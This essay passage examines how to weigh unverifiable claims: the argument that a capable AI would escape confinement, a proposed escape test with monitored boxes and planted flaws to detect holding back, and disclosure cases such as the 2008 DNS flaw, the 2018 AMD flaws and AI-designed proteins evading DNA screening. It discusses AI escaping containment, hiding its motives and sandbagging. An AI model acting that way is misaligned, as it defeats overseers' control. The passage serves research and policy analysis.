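Proponents of this argument predict an escape without knowing how it would happen. Yudkowsky defends this kind of prediction with a chess example in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He believes that Garry Kasparov is a better player than some lesser grandmaster, but he can't predict either player's moves and would guess the same "best move" for both in any position. He does predict that Kasparov will win, and a draw or a loss would count against that prediction. Similarly, a visitor to an unfamiliar city can't predict which turns a friend will take on the drive to the airport, but can be confident that they will get there.

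Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since updated the example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They could not predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a leading chess program, but could easily predict that it would beat them. They think the same will be true of AIs acting in the real world.

The comparison disposes of one objection, since a prediction can have content even if the person making it can't describe the steps. It doesn't give any reason to believe the prediction about boxes. The prediction about chess rests on a long record of games, a complete set of rules and a measured gap in strength. Under the Elo rating system, a player whose opponent is rated d points higher can expect a score of

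E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes an amateur rated about 1100 who took on Stockfish, which was rated about 3549. The gap of 2,449 points gives an expected score of roughly one in 1.3 million.

Chess players have ratings, but nobody has a rating for a superintelligence or for the people who would guard it. The record so far concerns weaker systems, some of which left their test environments in 2026. Even a novice knows that a chess program can only make legal moves, but nobody has a full list of what a computer, its software and its operators can be made to do, so an escape is easier to imagine but harder to forecast. A strong enough chess player can also always hope to beat an opponent who makes mistakes, whereas a barrier may have no way through, and then greater intelligence doesn't help.

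A rating also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces, but a confined AI starts at a severe disadvantage. Chess players have measured how much a handicap matters. The amateur played Stockfish with some of Stockfish's pieces removed. Two later sets of games used versions of Leela, another strong program, that volunteers had adapted to play with a handicap. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on Leela, reported them in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

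| Program and its handicap | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, without a rook | One amateur rated about 1100 | The amateur won 2% |
| Stockfish, without two bishops | The same amateur | The amateur won about 50% |
| Stockfish, without its queen | The same amateur | The amateur won 90% |
| Leela, without a rook, long games | Club players and masters averaging 2166 | Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 |
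| Leela, without a rook, fast games | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 |
| Leela, queen given up for a knight, fast games | International masters and grandmasters | One player came out ahead, by 20 to 14 |

A big enough handicap surely defeats any amount of skill, as the Stockfish results suggest, but the Leela results show how badly people can misjudge how big it must be. Kaufman writes that for decades everyone thought a master with an extra rook would obviously beat any computer at a slow pace. In Jerusalem, nobody won with an extra rook unless Stockfish later rated their moves at least 97% accurate.

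Leela's developers got these results by training it against programs that imitate human players, so it learned where people go wrong. Stockfish, by contrast, plays as if its opponent will find the best reply. Like Leela, a contained AI might gain more from studying the people guarding it than from looking for a flaw in the system that confines it.

The same games are also somewhat reassuring for people trying to contain an AI. Without a rook, Leela performed about 600 rating points worse in long games than in fast ones, so extra time to think helped the humans a great deal. In a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a LessWrong post that graphs thousands of handicap games, one inexperienced player described eventually beating Leela when it had no knights or bishops. After a few exchanges, Leela had so few possible moves that the player could check each one. A box that leaves an AI only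 a handful of possible actions may be safer for the same reason.

The post calls these games a possible "tiny analogue" of a confined AI, but its author gives them little weight. The figures probably overstate how well Leela does, because people who start winning tend to stop playing or move on to a harder handicap. The author instead doubts confinement because people will struggle to tell good AI research from research that only looks good, and because developers will keep making the AI smarter until the box can no longer hold it.

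### Reasons too dangerous to give

Sometimes a speaker has no exploit but has reasons she thinks would be harmful to publish. Yudkowsky was in this position in late 2021, when he debated AI risk in writing with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. They were discussing how AI would become generally intelligent, not how it would escape, but the listener has the same problem in both cases.

In a conversation with Yudkowsky about scientific reasoning, Ngo asked how they should proceed, since Yudkowsky thought it would be wrong to explain his model of what separates humans from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky replied that he had often learned the specifics of a subject and then realised that any specifics would have moved him in the same direction. He hoped to show Ngo that this was true here without giving the specifics. He said that if a theory about AI capabilities is true, "it is a disservice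 to Earth to speak it", and if it is false, an argument that relies on it is unsound.

There is a theorem behind his reply. A consistent reasoner's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

belief now = p × (belief if the specifics support the claim) + (1 − p) × (belief if they don't)

If Ngo were certain that the specifics would bring him to 80%, he should already be at 80%, and Yudkowsky would not need to reveal anything. But if he thought they were equally likely to bring him to 80% or 20%, he should be at 50%, and hearing that specifics exist should not move him.

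Ngo answered from experience that more specific knowledge doesn't move people's views in a predictable direction, and said it had moved him away from Yudkowsky's position. He had once found it fairly compelling that AI would advance explosively because humans had, by the standards of evolution. When he looked into the details, he concluded that the human leap came partly from a sharp cultural shift that AI training won't repeat. Yudkowsky then argued that AI can use more computing power in a way that brains can't, and Ngo said he had come to believe this less, too, after looking into it.

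Later in the same conversation, Ngo partly gave way. He said that talking through what it would take to invent a science of nanotechnology made Yudkowsky's view feel more compelling, though he wasn't sure how much of that came from a general intuition that "intelligence is magic". Specifics had moved him both ways, so a promise that the details would persuade is testimony about those details and needs support like any other testimony. In another of the conversations, on the growth of AI capabilities, Yudkowsky advised anyone who really knew what kind of breakthrough might lead to general AI to tell only a few carefully selected people. If Ngo had helped select them, they could have provided that support by telling him whether the specifics changed their minds.

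### A claim that survives every repair

Suppose engineers respond to the argument by improving the box. They cut the network connection, shield the hardware, restrict the AI's output to yes or no, and require two people to approve every answer. After each change, proponents of the argument reply that the AI will use something else. They would count an escape as confirmation, and would explain a failure to escape by saying that the AI wasn't capable enough yet or was waiting. If every result fits a claim equally well, every result has a likelihood ratio of 1, and no experiment can give anyone a reason to change their mind.

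The philosopher Antony Flew described this pattern in "Theology and Falsification", a short 1950 paper. Two explorers find a clearing with flowers and weeds, and one says that a gardener must tend it. They keep watch, then put up an electric fence and patrol it with bloodhounds, but they find no one. The believer concludes that the gardener is invisible, has no scent and doesn't feel shocks. His companion asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all. Flew thought "a thousand qualifications" could destroy a claim in this way.

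Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book on similar grounds. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI systems and wants to automate as much work as it can. They would lose a lot if governments halted AI development as Yudkowsky and Soares want, and they begin by acknowledging that critics think their work will destroy the world. Their conflict of interest matters less than it would if they were asking readers to trust secret evidence, because readers can check all of their reasoning.

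They ask for a theory that can be tested on earlier systems, not for an existing superintelligence as proof, and they call a theory that covers only future superintelligences "functionally unfalsifiable". They compare the suspicion that friendly AIs are hiding their motives to the suspicion that a colleague who brings cookies to the office means to poison everyone. Nothing in the colleague's behaviour rules this out, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They consider the book closer to theology than to science because it uses long chains of abstract reasoning to support theories about ideal, all-powerful beings. They don't consider belief in a flat Earth theological in this sense, because it at least comes from misreading observations.

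Most of the essay is about what AIs will want, so it bears more directly on the second premise than on whether a way out exists. But the conversations with Ngo show how the charge could also apply to predictions about capability. Yudkowsky considered whether the "shallow" methods of 2021 might produce correct science papers within five years. He thought it very unlikely, though he could not rule it out, and said a system that did so would probably have learned something deep. Unless someone specifies beforehand how to tell deep from shallow, a person could keep this view however many correct papers such systems produced.

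Other listeners object to how vague warnings affect people. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, said that many researchers there believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who had criticised such fears in his 2023 talk *Intelligence is not Enough*, wrote a reply that Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Cantrill complained that when people ask how it would happen, the answers are always hand-waving. Coxon had mentioned biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure without elaborating, and was an expert in neither. On a podcast, Cantrill said that talk of biological weapons "leaves so much to the imagination that we insert with fear". He also said he had once caused needless panic among less technical friends. He thinks the public trusts experts to be careful because it can't check what they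 say.

Cantrill asked for a biologist to weigh in. That is a reasonable request to make of anyone who hints at a specific danger, since a biologist could examine the details privately and vouch for them. Nobody can vouch for a method that no one has thought of, so people who warn of an unforeseeable escape have even more reason to say plainly that they are making an argument and know of no method.

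### How defenders reply

Some of the direct replies to Barnett and colleagues do little to support the claim. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the LessWrong user S.K. calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate quirk that makes his arguments look worse than they are. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to its insistence on empirical evidence alone, and said Yudkowsky had anticipated that demand years earlier. An argument can be good without an experiment behind it, but Barnett and colleagues also answer the arguments, and a reader who finds both sides plausible still needs some way to choose.

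Yudkowsky gave a fuller reply to Ngo, who had pressed him for successful advance predictions from expected utility theory, the account of rational choice that underlies much of his case. He said the theory's predictions come true all the time but are too obvious to impress anyone. If somebody wants money and a regulation blocks one way of getting it, the theory predicts that they will look for a way around the regulation. He thought his forecasts of catastrophe required only predictions of this ordinary kind. Ngo answered that people can claim any theory fits what they already know, that clever people have often overestimated such a fit, and that advance predictions are about the only reliable protection against this error. Yudkowsky said he would love to have such predictions, but that a person lost in a forest still has to guess which way is north, and would be wrong only to walk as confidently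 as someone with a map.

The example about money applies well to confinement. It gives a good reason to expect a capable AI with the wrong goals to look for a way out, but it doesn't show that the AI will find one, since plenty of people fail to get around regulations. Yudkowsky's confidence is also hard to reconcile with being careful. When Ngo asked for the probability that some unforeseen "miracle" would save humanity, he would say only that it was below 10%.

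A better defence starts from the fact that engineers who patch a gap in a box have found a real gap, whereas the explorers in Flew's clearing never find any trace of the gardener. Each repair is evidence that boxes of that kind have gaps, so it does not refute the claim. A long and skilful search that finds nothing to repair should count against the claim. Someone who would not lower their confidence even then is in the same position as Flew's believer.

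The claim also looks worse than it is because no number of failed attempts can refute it, whereas one escape would refute the claim that a box is secure. That asymmetry is not evidence for either claim. A company that says its box would hold a superintelligence can't test that today any more than Yudkowsky can test the opposite, and the company is proposing to rely on the box.

The rest of the objection concerns the word "sufficiently". If a sufficiently capable AI is defined as one that can get out, the claim is true by definition, because any AI that stays in counts as insufficiently capable. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed. Answering that question requires measuring capability by something other than escape.

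### A version that could fail

Kaufman's contest on the chess site Lichess is a small example of how to do this. He named the handicap, a queen for a knight, and offered $300 to the first titled player rated above 2500 who came out ahead over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Anyone could tell whether a player had won. After the chess engine Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, he had to change the terms. He gave the humans an extra second per move, and Leela's performance fell by more than 100 rating points. For the next contest, he announced in advance when he would relax the time limit.

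A claim about confinement needs the same parts: named barriers, an independently measured level of capability, a deadline, and results that its proponent agrees would lower their confidence.

> By 31 December 2027, a model that completes at least half of a fixed set of software tasks, each taking a skilled engineer a week, will escape from a box at least once in 200 attempts of 24 hours each. The box will have no network connection and a text channel that two people monitor. To escape, the model must report a random number stored outside the box, by a route the box's designers did not list beforehand.

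The designers list the escape routes they foresee because the claim concerns ways that nobody can name. If the model uses a listed route, the box was badly built, but the escape doesn't show that the model found a way nobody could name. The designers can publish a hash of the list before the test and reveal the list afterwards. The box should sit inside a second sealed enclosure, so that a model that gets out reaches only the random number. The designers should also plant a flaw of known difficulty in a separate copy of the box. If the model doesn't find that flaw, it may be unable to search properly or may be holding back, so its failure to escape the original box means little.

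Suppose proponents say the test would produce an escape with probability 0.7 if their view is right, and sceptics say 0.1 if it is wrong. An escape then has a likelihood ratio of 7 and raises an undecided reader's confidence in the proponents' view from 50% to about 88%. No escape has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.9, or one third, and lowers it to 25%. If a more capable model also failed to escape the following year, and that result were equally informative, her confidence would fall to 10%.

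The number of attempts matters as much as the deadline. A 70% chance of at least one escape in 200 attempts implies a rate of about 0.6% per attempt. If the rate were 0.1%, the test would probably find no escapes, yet a company that ran the model a thousand times would have a 63% chance of at least one. Proponents who think escapes are that rare should say so before the test and ask for more attempts.

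Yudkowsky and Soares could object that a model at this level is not a superintelligence. In their book they argue that engineers can test their ideas only while AI is too weak to be dangerous, and that those ideas must then work the first time on an AI strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through a long middle range in which it can resist control in some circumstances and not in others, as a company like Microsoft can today. If they are right, that middle range is the time to run the test repeatedly, with the same barriers and better models.

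Kaufman can already do something like this for chess. He estimates that, in slow games, Leela is an even match for a player rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook, and for one rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight. Equivalent figures for boxes would give the level of capability at which each barrier fails half the time. Each test would strengthen the case for an escape that nobody can name if stronger barriers kept failing at only slightly higher levels. If some barriers held while the models improved greatly, people who make that case would have to explain why they expected the next model to be different.

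## The DNS flaw of 2008 and the AMD flaws of 2018: experts vouch for hidden details

Someone who has an exploit can show it to a few experts and ask everyone else to take the experts' word for it. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, did this in 2008 with a flaw in the internet's naming system, and CTS Labs, a small Israeli firm, did it in 2018 with flaws in AMD's processors. In both cases the flaws were real, as the experts said. Kaminsky's loudest critic withdrew his doubts within a day, but many in the industry kept accusing CTS Labs of exaggeration even after several experts had confirmed its findings.

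### A secret among sixteen companies

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the name of a website into the numerical address of the computer that hosts it. DNS servers store the answers they receive in a cache so they don't have to repeat the lookup. CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) describes an attack that inserts a forged answer into that cache. People who rely on the server are then sent to the wrong computer even if they type the website's name correctly. Criminals could use this to send people to bogus websites, corrupt their email and break into accounts through password recovery, according to CircleID, a news site about internet infrastructure.

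Experts had known about cache poisoning for years but thought it was difficult. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) recounts that Kaminsky, who worked for the security firm IOActive, found a much easier way to do it while looking for a better method of streaming video. On 31 March 2008 he explained it at Microsoft's headquarters to representatives of 16 companies that make DNS software. They decided that the problem was real and agreed to release their patches on the same day. If one company had released its patch early, attackers could have studied it and attacked the other companies' customers.

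The problem stayed secret for 14 weeks, even as more companies learned of it as the date approached. For example, CERT/CC's list of vendors shows that the security company Check Point was told on 5 May and later reported that its products were not vulnerable.

The patches came out on 8 July. An alert from US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, stated that recent research had produced "extremely effective" ways of poisoning caches and that these worked reliably against most current DNS software, but it did not describe them. The next day Kaminsky asked other researchers not to investigate until August, when he would give the details at Black Hat, a security conference. He wanted to press companies and internet providers to install the patches without revealing the flaw to criminals.

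### What the sceptics doubted

No expert disputed that DNS had a gap, but the sceptics doubted that Kaminsky had found anything new. Each DNS query carries an identification number with about 65,000 possible values, and a forger who guesses it can pass off a false reply as the real one. In *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning*, Bellovin (2008) pointed out that the DNS expert Paul Vixie had described this weakness in 1995, under the heading "What We Cannot Fix".

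*Hackers gang up on Kaminsky over DNS* (McMillan, 2008) reported skeptical reactions to the flaw. Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security wrote that the attack was just another illustration of a problem known since the 1990s. A blogger at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, suspected that somebody had published the same flaw three years earlier. An anonymous commenter predicted a flood of interviews about "another overhyped bug by Dan Kaminsky". Kaminsky admitted that he was breaking the rules by boasting about an attack that nobody could work out from the official notice.

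*CERT VU#800113 Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (Gilmore, 2008) quotes two opposing reactions from a mailing list for DNS operators. Lutz Donnerhacke called the notice a very weak claim and asked what was really new. Bert Hubert told him to worry, and to trust the story until it became public and he could test it himself.

Two experts whom Kaminsky had briefed answered the sceptics. Vixie, whose organisation makes the most widely used DNS server software, said that this was a different problem from the one of three years before. David Dagon, a researcher at Georgia Tech, argued in McMillan's report that so many companies would not have released patches together without a good reason. The joint release was good evidence because anyone could see it and it would have been very hard to fake. Competing companies had spent months changing software that their customers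 depended on, and they would hardly have done so for a repackaged flaw unless Kaminsky had fooled the engineers at all 16.

On 9 July, Kaminsky explained the attack to Ptacek and a colleague by telephone. Financial Cryptography's *DNS rebinding attack/patch* (2008) quotes Ptacek's next post, which told readers to patch and added, "Dan Was Right. I Was Wrong." He said that Kaminsky had made the attack far easier than he had foreseen. Ptacek had only heard an explanation and does not mention running any code, but he understood DNS well enough to look for holes in the explanation. His confirmation was strong evidence because he had just publicly dismissed the claim and would have been very unlikely to reverse himself if it were false.

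The experts' vouching still didn't satisfy everybody who had to act. In a post to the Dailydave mailing list on 18 July, Richard Bejtlich wrote that people who advise management can't tell executives to "trust Dan", since they have to weigh costs and benefits. Vixie replied that it wasn't only Dan, because a powerful group of DNS experts had reacted with alarm and were lending their names. He also asked whether Bejtlich would have preferred the attack published on the first day, before he could patch. Vixie's answer settles whether to believe the claim, but Bejtlich still needed some of the details to work out how exposed a particular company was and what the patch might break.

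Ptacek's change of mind also had limits, because he had vouched for the attack without endorsing how Kaminsky was announcing it. In a Dailydave post on 19 July, he still objected to Kaminsky's appeal to gag researchers who found the flaw themselves, and remarked on how much press Kaminsky was getting just before his talk.

### What the patch gave away

A patch can reveal the flaw it repairs, because anyone can compare the new version with the old one and see what changed. "All patches can be reverse engineered," Kaminsky said, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *DNS May Be Patched but Danger Still Lurks* (2008). He and the vendors therefore chose a broad repair that added a second random number for a forger to guess, which cut the chance of a correct guess from one in 65,000 to as little as one in 2 billion. Kaminsky said there were 15 ways to carry out the attack and that this design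 made all of them harder, including ones nobody had found yet. *And DJB's $500 is safe for another day* (2008), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes him as saying that they were deploying an excellent design "to provide no information".

Anyone who examined the 2008 DNS patch could tell that the attack involved forged replies and guessing, and US-CERT openly named the repair in its alert. But the patch did not show how Kaminsky had made guessing so much easier.

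The broad patch hid the new flaw, but it also made Kaminsky's claim less credible. Specialists had recommended the same repair for years, so when Ptacek saw it he concluded that the flaw must be the old one. A patch aimed only at the new attack would have convinced him that the flaw was new, but it would also have revealed the attack to attackers. A laboratory that repairs its AI test environments has the same choice. If other laboratories have copied the design, a narrow repair by one of them shows outsiders where to look for the flaw in the others.

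### Thirteen days

According to a participant in the MetaFilter discussion, Kaminsky had estimated that others would need about four weeks to construct the attack, even with the patch available. *Thoughts on Latest Kaminsky DNS Issue* (2008), a post on Bejtlich's TaoSecurity blog, reproduces a theory that an outsider published on 9 July, one day after the patches. Bejtlich thought the theory was partly right.

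On 21 July, Halvar Flake, who specialises in taking software apart to see how it works, published his own guess at the flaw in *DNS Speculation* (Flake, 2008). He approved of everything Kaminsky had done except the request for silence. He supposed that an average person with some background in security would need N days to work out the flaw, and that a clever criminal who makes a living from fraud might need N/4. Nobody knew what N was, because the people who could have found out had agreed not to discuss it. By his reasoning, a month of silence protects people for the whole month only if N is more than 120 days, and if N is four days, criminals have the attack after one day.

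Flake's own attempt suggested that N was small. He was preparing for an exam, had hardly worked on network protocols, and had spent a few minutes every other evening reading a beginner's text on DNS. He expected experts to laugh at his guess and wrote that it was almost certainly wrong. Alexander Sotirov, another researcher, said Flake had 95% of the attack and the rest was easy to fill in. If N was roughly 13 days, the time since the patches, a motivated criminal would have needed about three.

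Hours after Flake's post, Ptacek's firm, Matasano, published a full explanation on its blog. CircleID's *DNS Security Flaw Secret Leaked Prior to Set Date* reprints Ptacek's apology. Kaminsky had told him about the flaw in confidence, and Matasano had prepared an article for the day the details became public but posted it early by mistake. The firm took it down as soon as it noticed, but copies had already spread. Ptacek wrote that the firm had accidentally verified another researcher's results. *DNS issue accidentally leaked?* (2008), a message to DNS operators, noted that the apology confirmed that the deleted article was accurate.

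Sotirov asked how Matasano could leak something that was already public. A Dailydave subscriber called Parity answered that before the leak, nobody outside Kaminsky's circle, not even Flake, could tell whether Flake had found Kaminsky's attack. Matasano could tell, but had promised to say nothing. Parity would have accepted a confirmation from anybody else.

Both had a point. A skilled attacker could have tested Flake's guess on their own server and corrected it, so Matasano's article probably saved them only a little time. It helped less skilled attackers more, because it gave them the whole method, ready to use, from a firm known to have spoken with Kaminsky by telephone. Matasano's word counted for more than a rumour because Matasano knew the answer. Any trusted verifier is in this position, and has to refuse to comment on wrong guesses as well as right ones, because if she denies the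 wrong ones, her silence reveals the right one.

Ptacek was the most persuasive expert to vouch for Kaminsky, and briefing him led to the leak. *Researcher Urges Prompt Patch to Fix DNS Flaw* (Prince, 2008) reported that attack code was circulating by 24 July. Kaminsky told reporters that day that he was glad the internet had had at least 13 days' notice, according to VentureBeat. *Kaminsky presentation slides* (Moen, 2008) dates his talk to 6 August, a day earlier than the press had announced. He said there that patches protected more than 120 million broadband users, or 42% of subscribers. About 70% of Fortune 500 companies had reportedly patched their mail servers.

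The embargo gave many operators time to patch, though less than half as much as Kaminsky had planned. It gave no protection against anyone who already knew about the flaw. On 13 August, Schneier on Security's *The DNS Vulnerability* (2008) added a note that someone else had discovered the flaw before Kaminsky.

### Thirteen flaws and a day's notice

On 13 March 2018, CTS Labs, a firm with six employees and little more than a year old, announced 13 flaws in AMD's processors and the chips that support them. It had told AMD the day before. Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018) describes a polished website with video interviews and pictures for journalists, at an address registered at least three weeks earlier. The public report gave no technical details but included a disclaimer that the firm might have an economic interest in the share prices of the companies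 it wrote about.

Between about 30 minutes and three hours later, depending on the account, Viceroy Research, which bets on falling share prices, published 25 pages arguing that AMD was worth $0.00 and would have to file for bankruptcy. That was too little time to write 25 pages. Viceroy's founder, Fraser Perring, said that an anonymous source had emailed him a draft of CTS Labs' report beforehand, and that he had then taken a sizeable position against AMD. CTS Labs said that Viceroy wasn't a client, and Motherboard found no evidence that the two had worked together.

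The firm was less clear about who else had seen its work. In a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal (2018), its executives said they had shared the findings with some paying clients. But according to SearchSecurity's *Leaked report on AMD chip flaws raises ethical disclosure questions*, a spokesperson said that no one had received the report apart from the vendors and an outside reviewer. Reuters also reported that short selling of AMD's stock had risen by about 15 million shares over the two trading days before the announcement, to its highest level since at least 2010. The stock closed up 1% on the day of the announcement.

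Ilia Luk-Zilberman, the firm's chief technology officer, defended its approach in an open letter, *Response to the amdflaws publication*. He objected that under coordinated disclosure the vendor decides whether its customers hear about a danger during the embargo, and that if the vendor misses the deadline, the finder publishes the details anyway and the customers suffer. He would tell the public on the first day that flaws exist and what harm they could do, but withhold the details of a flaw until the vendor has fixed it. He acknowledged that it was hard to convince people without the details, and wrote that his firm had been paying the "price of disbelief" for the past 24 hours.

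Google's Project Zero has since started doing something similar with its early notices, but those don't describe the harm, and they come from a team with a long public record. CTS Labs had never published a flaw before. Tom's Hardware called its position a "catch-22 of credibility", because reporters could neither examine the details nor rely on the firm's reputation. eWeek reported that Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, thought the announcement looked more like stock manipulation than a security advisory.

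### A week's work for $16,000

The outside reviewer was Trail of Bits, a security firm in New York. Its chief executive, Dan Guido, wrote on the day of the announcement that, regardless of the hype, the bugs were real and the exploit code worked. Tenable's *AMD Flaws Acknowledged* concluded that the announcement would have been difficult to take seriously without his firm's statement.

CTS Labs had arranged the review rather well. Its executives told Cutress (2018), in *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs*, that they had wanted a validator who would do the work instead of just agreeing. They therefore wrote a report on each flaw and supplied working exploits and step-by-step instructions, so that Trail of Bits could reproduce every result without talking to them. The work took an analyst about a week.

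Trail of Bits charged $16,000. Guido had expected to look at one flaw out of curiosity, and sent an invoice when 13 arrived. He said he held no position in AMD's shares and had no arrangement to benefit from the research. The fee gives some reason for suspicion, but AMD had received the same material and would soon announce what it found. If the code had not worked, a firm whose business depends on its technical judgement would have lost far more than $16,000.

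Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018), published two days after the announcement, confirmed that the exploits worked as described on the hardware the firm tested, but left it to AMD to assess their full impact. It said the firm had advised its client, CTS Labs, to report the flaws through a public coordinating body. It also said that most users faced no immediate risk, which a reviewer trying to please the client would have left out. Even with the full details, it said, most attackers could not manage the development work needed to exploit the flaws.

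A second reviewer, Check Point, was more independent but checked less. CTS Labs had approached it, but it took no payment and had no relationship with the firm. Check Point Research's *Check Point Responds to AMD Flaws* (2018) confirmed two of the 13 flaws, on hardware that CTS Labs had used for its own research. Check Point said it couldn't verify the rest because it lacked the server processors. It called the manner of publication very irresponsible and thought CTS Labs' wording misrepresented the danger. According to SecurityWeek's *AMD Chip Flaws Confirmed by More Researchers*, Alex Ionescu, a respected Windows expert at the security company CrowdStrike, also confirmed the findings and took the danger more seriously.

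### Real flaws, disputed danger

AMD published its assessment on 20 March, eight days after hearing from CTS Labs. *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits* (Cutress, 2018) reports that the company acknowledged the flaws, promised repairs within weeks, and stressed that an attacker would first need administrative access, or full control of the operating system. AMD argued that someone with that much control already has many other ways to do harm. To show how hard the flaws were to exploit, it referred readers to the post by Trail of Bits, the reviewer CTS Labs had hired.

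In *CTS-Labs Response to AMD's Initial Assessment of Vulnerabilities*, CTS Labs asks why, in that case, AMD had built a secure processor at all. This is a small, separate processor inside the main one, meant partly to keep secrets from administrators. One feature that depends on it encrypts cloud customers' data so that a dishonest employee of the cloud company can't read it. An intruder could also use the flaws to hide malicious software where it would survive a reinstallation of the operating system. Trail of Bits also lists these effects.

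CTS Labs is right that a flaw that defeats a barrier against administrators is real, even if only an administrator can use it. AMD evidently agrees in practice, since its May security bulletin (AMD, 2026) announces fixes for several flaws in its server processors, including one that requires administrator access. But AMD and Trail of Bits are right that ordinary users had little to fear, because someone who already controls a home computer can read its files without touching the secure processor. A cloud company that had promised to protect customers from its own staff had much more reason to worry. CTS Labs' report and Viceroy's price of $0.00 suggested a greater danger than any of the reviewers supported.

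The two companies also disagreed about repairs. CTS Labs expected them to take many months and thought one group of flaws might require new hardware. AMD later told Tom's Hardware (*AMD Ships Vulnerability Patches To Ecosystem Partners*) that within about 30 days it had sent its partners patches for that group and for its server processors. But those patches were still in final testing in May, so customers waited longer than AMD had implied when it said "weeks".

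### What each verifier could vouch for

An announcement like this usually makes four claims, and people disputed a different one in each case. In 2008 they doubted that Kaminsky knew of anything new, which a single phone call could settle. In 2018 the argument soon moved from whether the AMD flaws existed to how much they mattered.

| Verifier | What they saw | What they stood to gain or lose | Exists, and the claimant knows it | Works | Matters |
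|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS vendors | Kaminsky's briefing | Months of work on patches | Yes | Judged it exploitable | Yes, and patched together |
| Ptacek | A telephone explanation | Had publicly dismissed the claim | Yes | Judged from the explanation | Yes, and told readers to patch |
| Trail of Bits | Full reports and exploit code | A $16,000 fee and its reputation | Yes, all 13 flaws | Yes, on the hardware it tested | No immediate risk for most users |
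| Check Point | Details and CTS Labs' hardware | No fee, no relationship | Yes, two flaws | Yes, for those two | A real risk, but misrepresented |
| AMD | Full reports and exploit code | Its sales and share price | Yes | Yes, with administrative access | Less than CTS Labs said |

AMD is the most convincing source in the table on whether the flaws existed, because it had every reason to deny them. That same interest makes it one of the least convincing on whether they mattered. Trail of Bits was most believable where its findings disappointed its client. The DNS vendors' credibility did not vary by claim in this way, because the patches they worked so hard on supported all four of Kaminsky's claims.

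In both cases the claimant chose who saw the details. This did little harm to Kaminsky's credibility, because he included a man who had just attacked him in public. CTS Labs told Cutress that Israeli export law barred it from sharing the details abroad except with companies that could help fix the flaws. Cutress's legal contacts said no such restriction existed. Whether or not it did, CTS Labs withheld the details from the independent researchers and journalists who had the most doubts.

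Luk-Zilberman wrote that next time he would use five validators. In the earlier example, one careful confirmation raised a reader's belief from 43% to 94%, so four more could have added at most six percentage points to the belief that the flaws were real. They would have added nothing to the belief that AMD's customers were in serious danger unless someone had asked them about that danger. CTS Labs could have asked Trail of Bits about it before the announcement and published the answer on its website with the videos.

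## The DNA-screening gap of 2025: details held by a third party

Dan Kaminsky and CTS Labs each chose a few experts to see the details of the flaws they had found, and everyone else had to take those experts' word. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and their colleagues reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could produce versions of dangerous proteins that DNA companies' screening software missed. They gave outsiders another option by placing their most sensitive data and code with a nonprofit organisation, where researchers can apply to see them.

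### What DNA screening is meant to stop

Proteins perform most of the functions of living cells, and DNA carries the instructions for making them. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that a scientist who wants to study a protein can order the DNA for it from a company, which ships a vial within days. Someone who wanted to make a poison could try to order DNA the same way, so many of these companies check what each customer orders.

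DNA synthesis companies use software that compares each order with databases of known toxins and disease-causing organisms and flags close matches for review. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, a 2026 review, companies also check that the customer's institution is legitimate and that the stated purpose is plausible. Because the software mostly looks for resemblance and does not work out what a protein does, a harmful sequence unlike anything in the databases could get through.

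Screening protects people only where companies use it. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree on common screening practices, included more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries by late 2025. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have put forward guidance or legislation to make screening more systematic.

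### Seventy-two proteins and 76,000 variants

Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a concrete example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity in autumn 2023. He and Wittmann, an applied scientist at the company, used AI to generate thousands of variants of the poison ricin and asked DNA makers whether their screening software would detect them. Virtually all of the variants went undetected. Microsoft names two companies that ran this first test, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, while *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, mentions four. Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, ran 10,000 variants of a toxin through his own product, and it caught almost none of them.

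Ricin might have been a special case, so the team widened the test to 72 proteins. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, said in a Microsoft podcast that the list had 62 toxins, chosen because they were under export controls or raised other concerns, and ten viral proteins. The team generated roughly 76,000 variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, and ran them through four screening tools. Employees of RTX BBN, Battelle and Aclid, which all make such software, co-wrote the paper. The results identify the tools only by number, presumably to hide which was easiest to get past.

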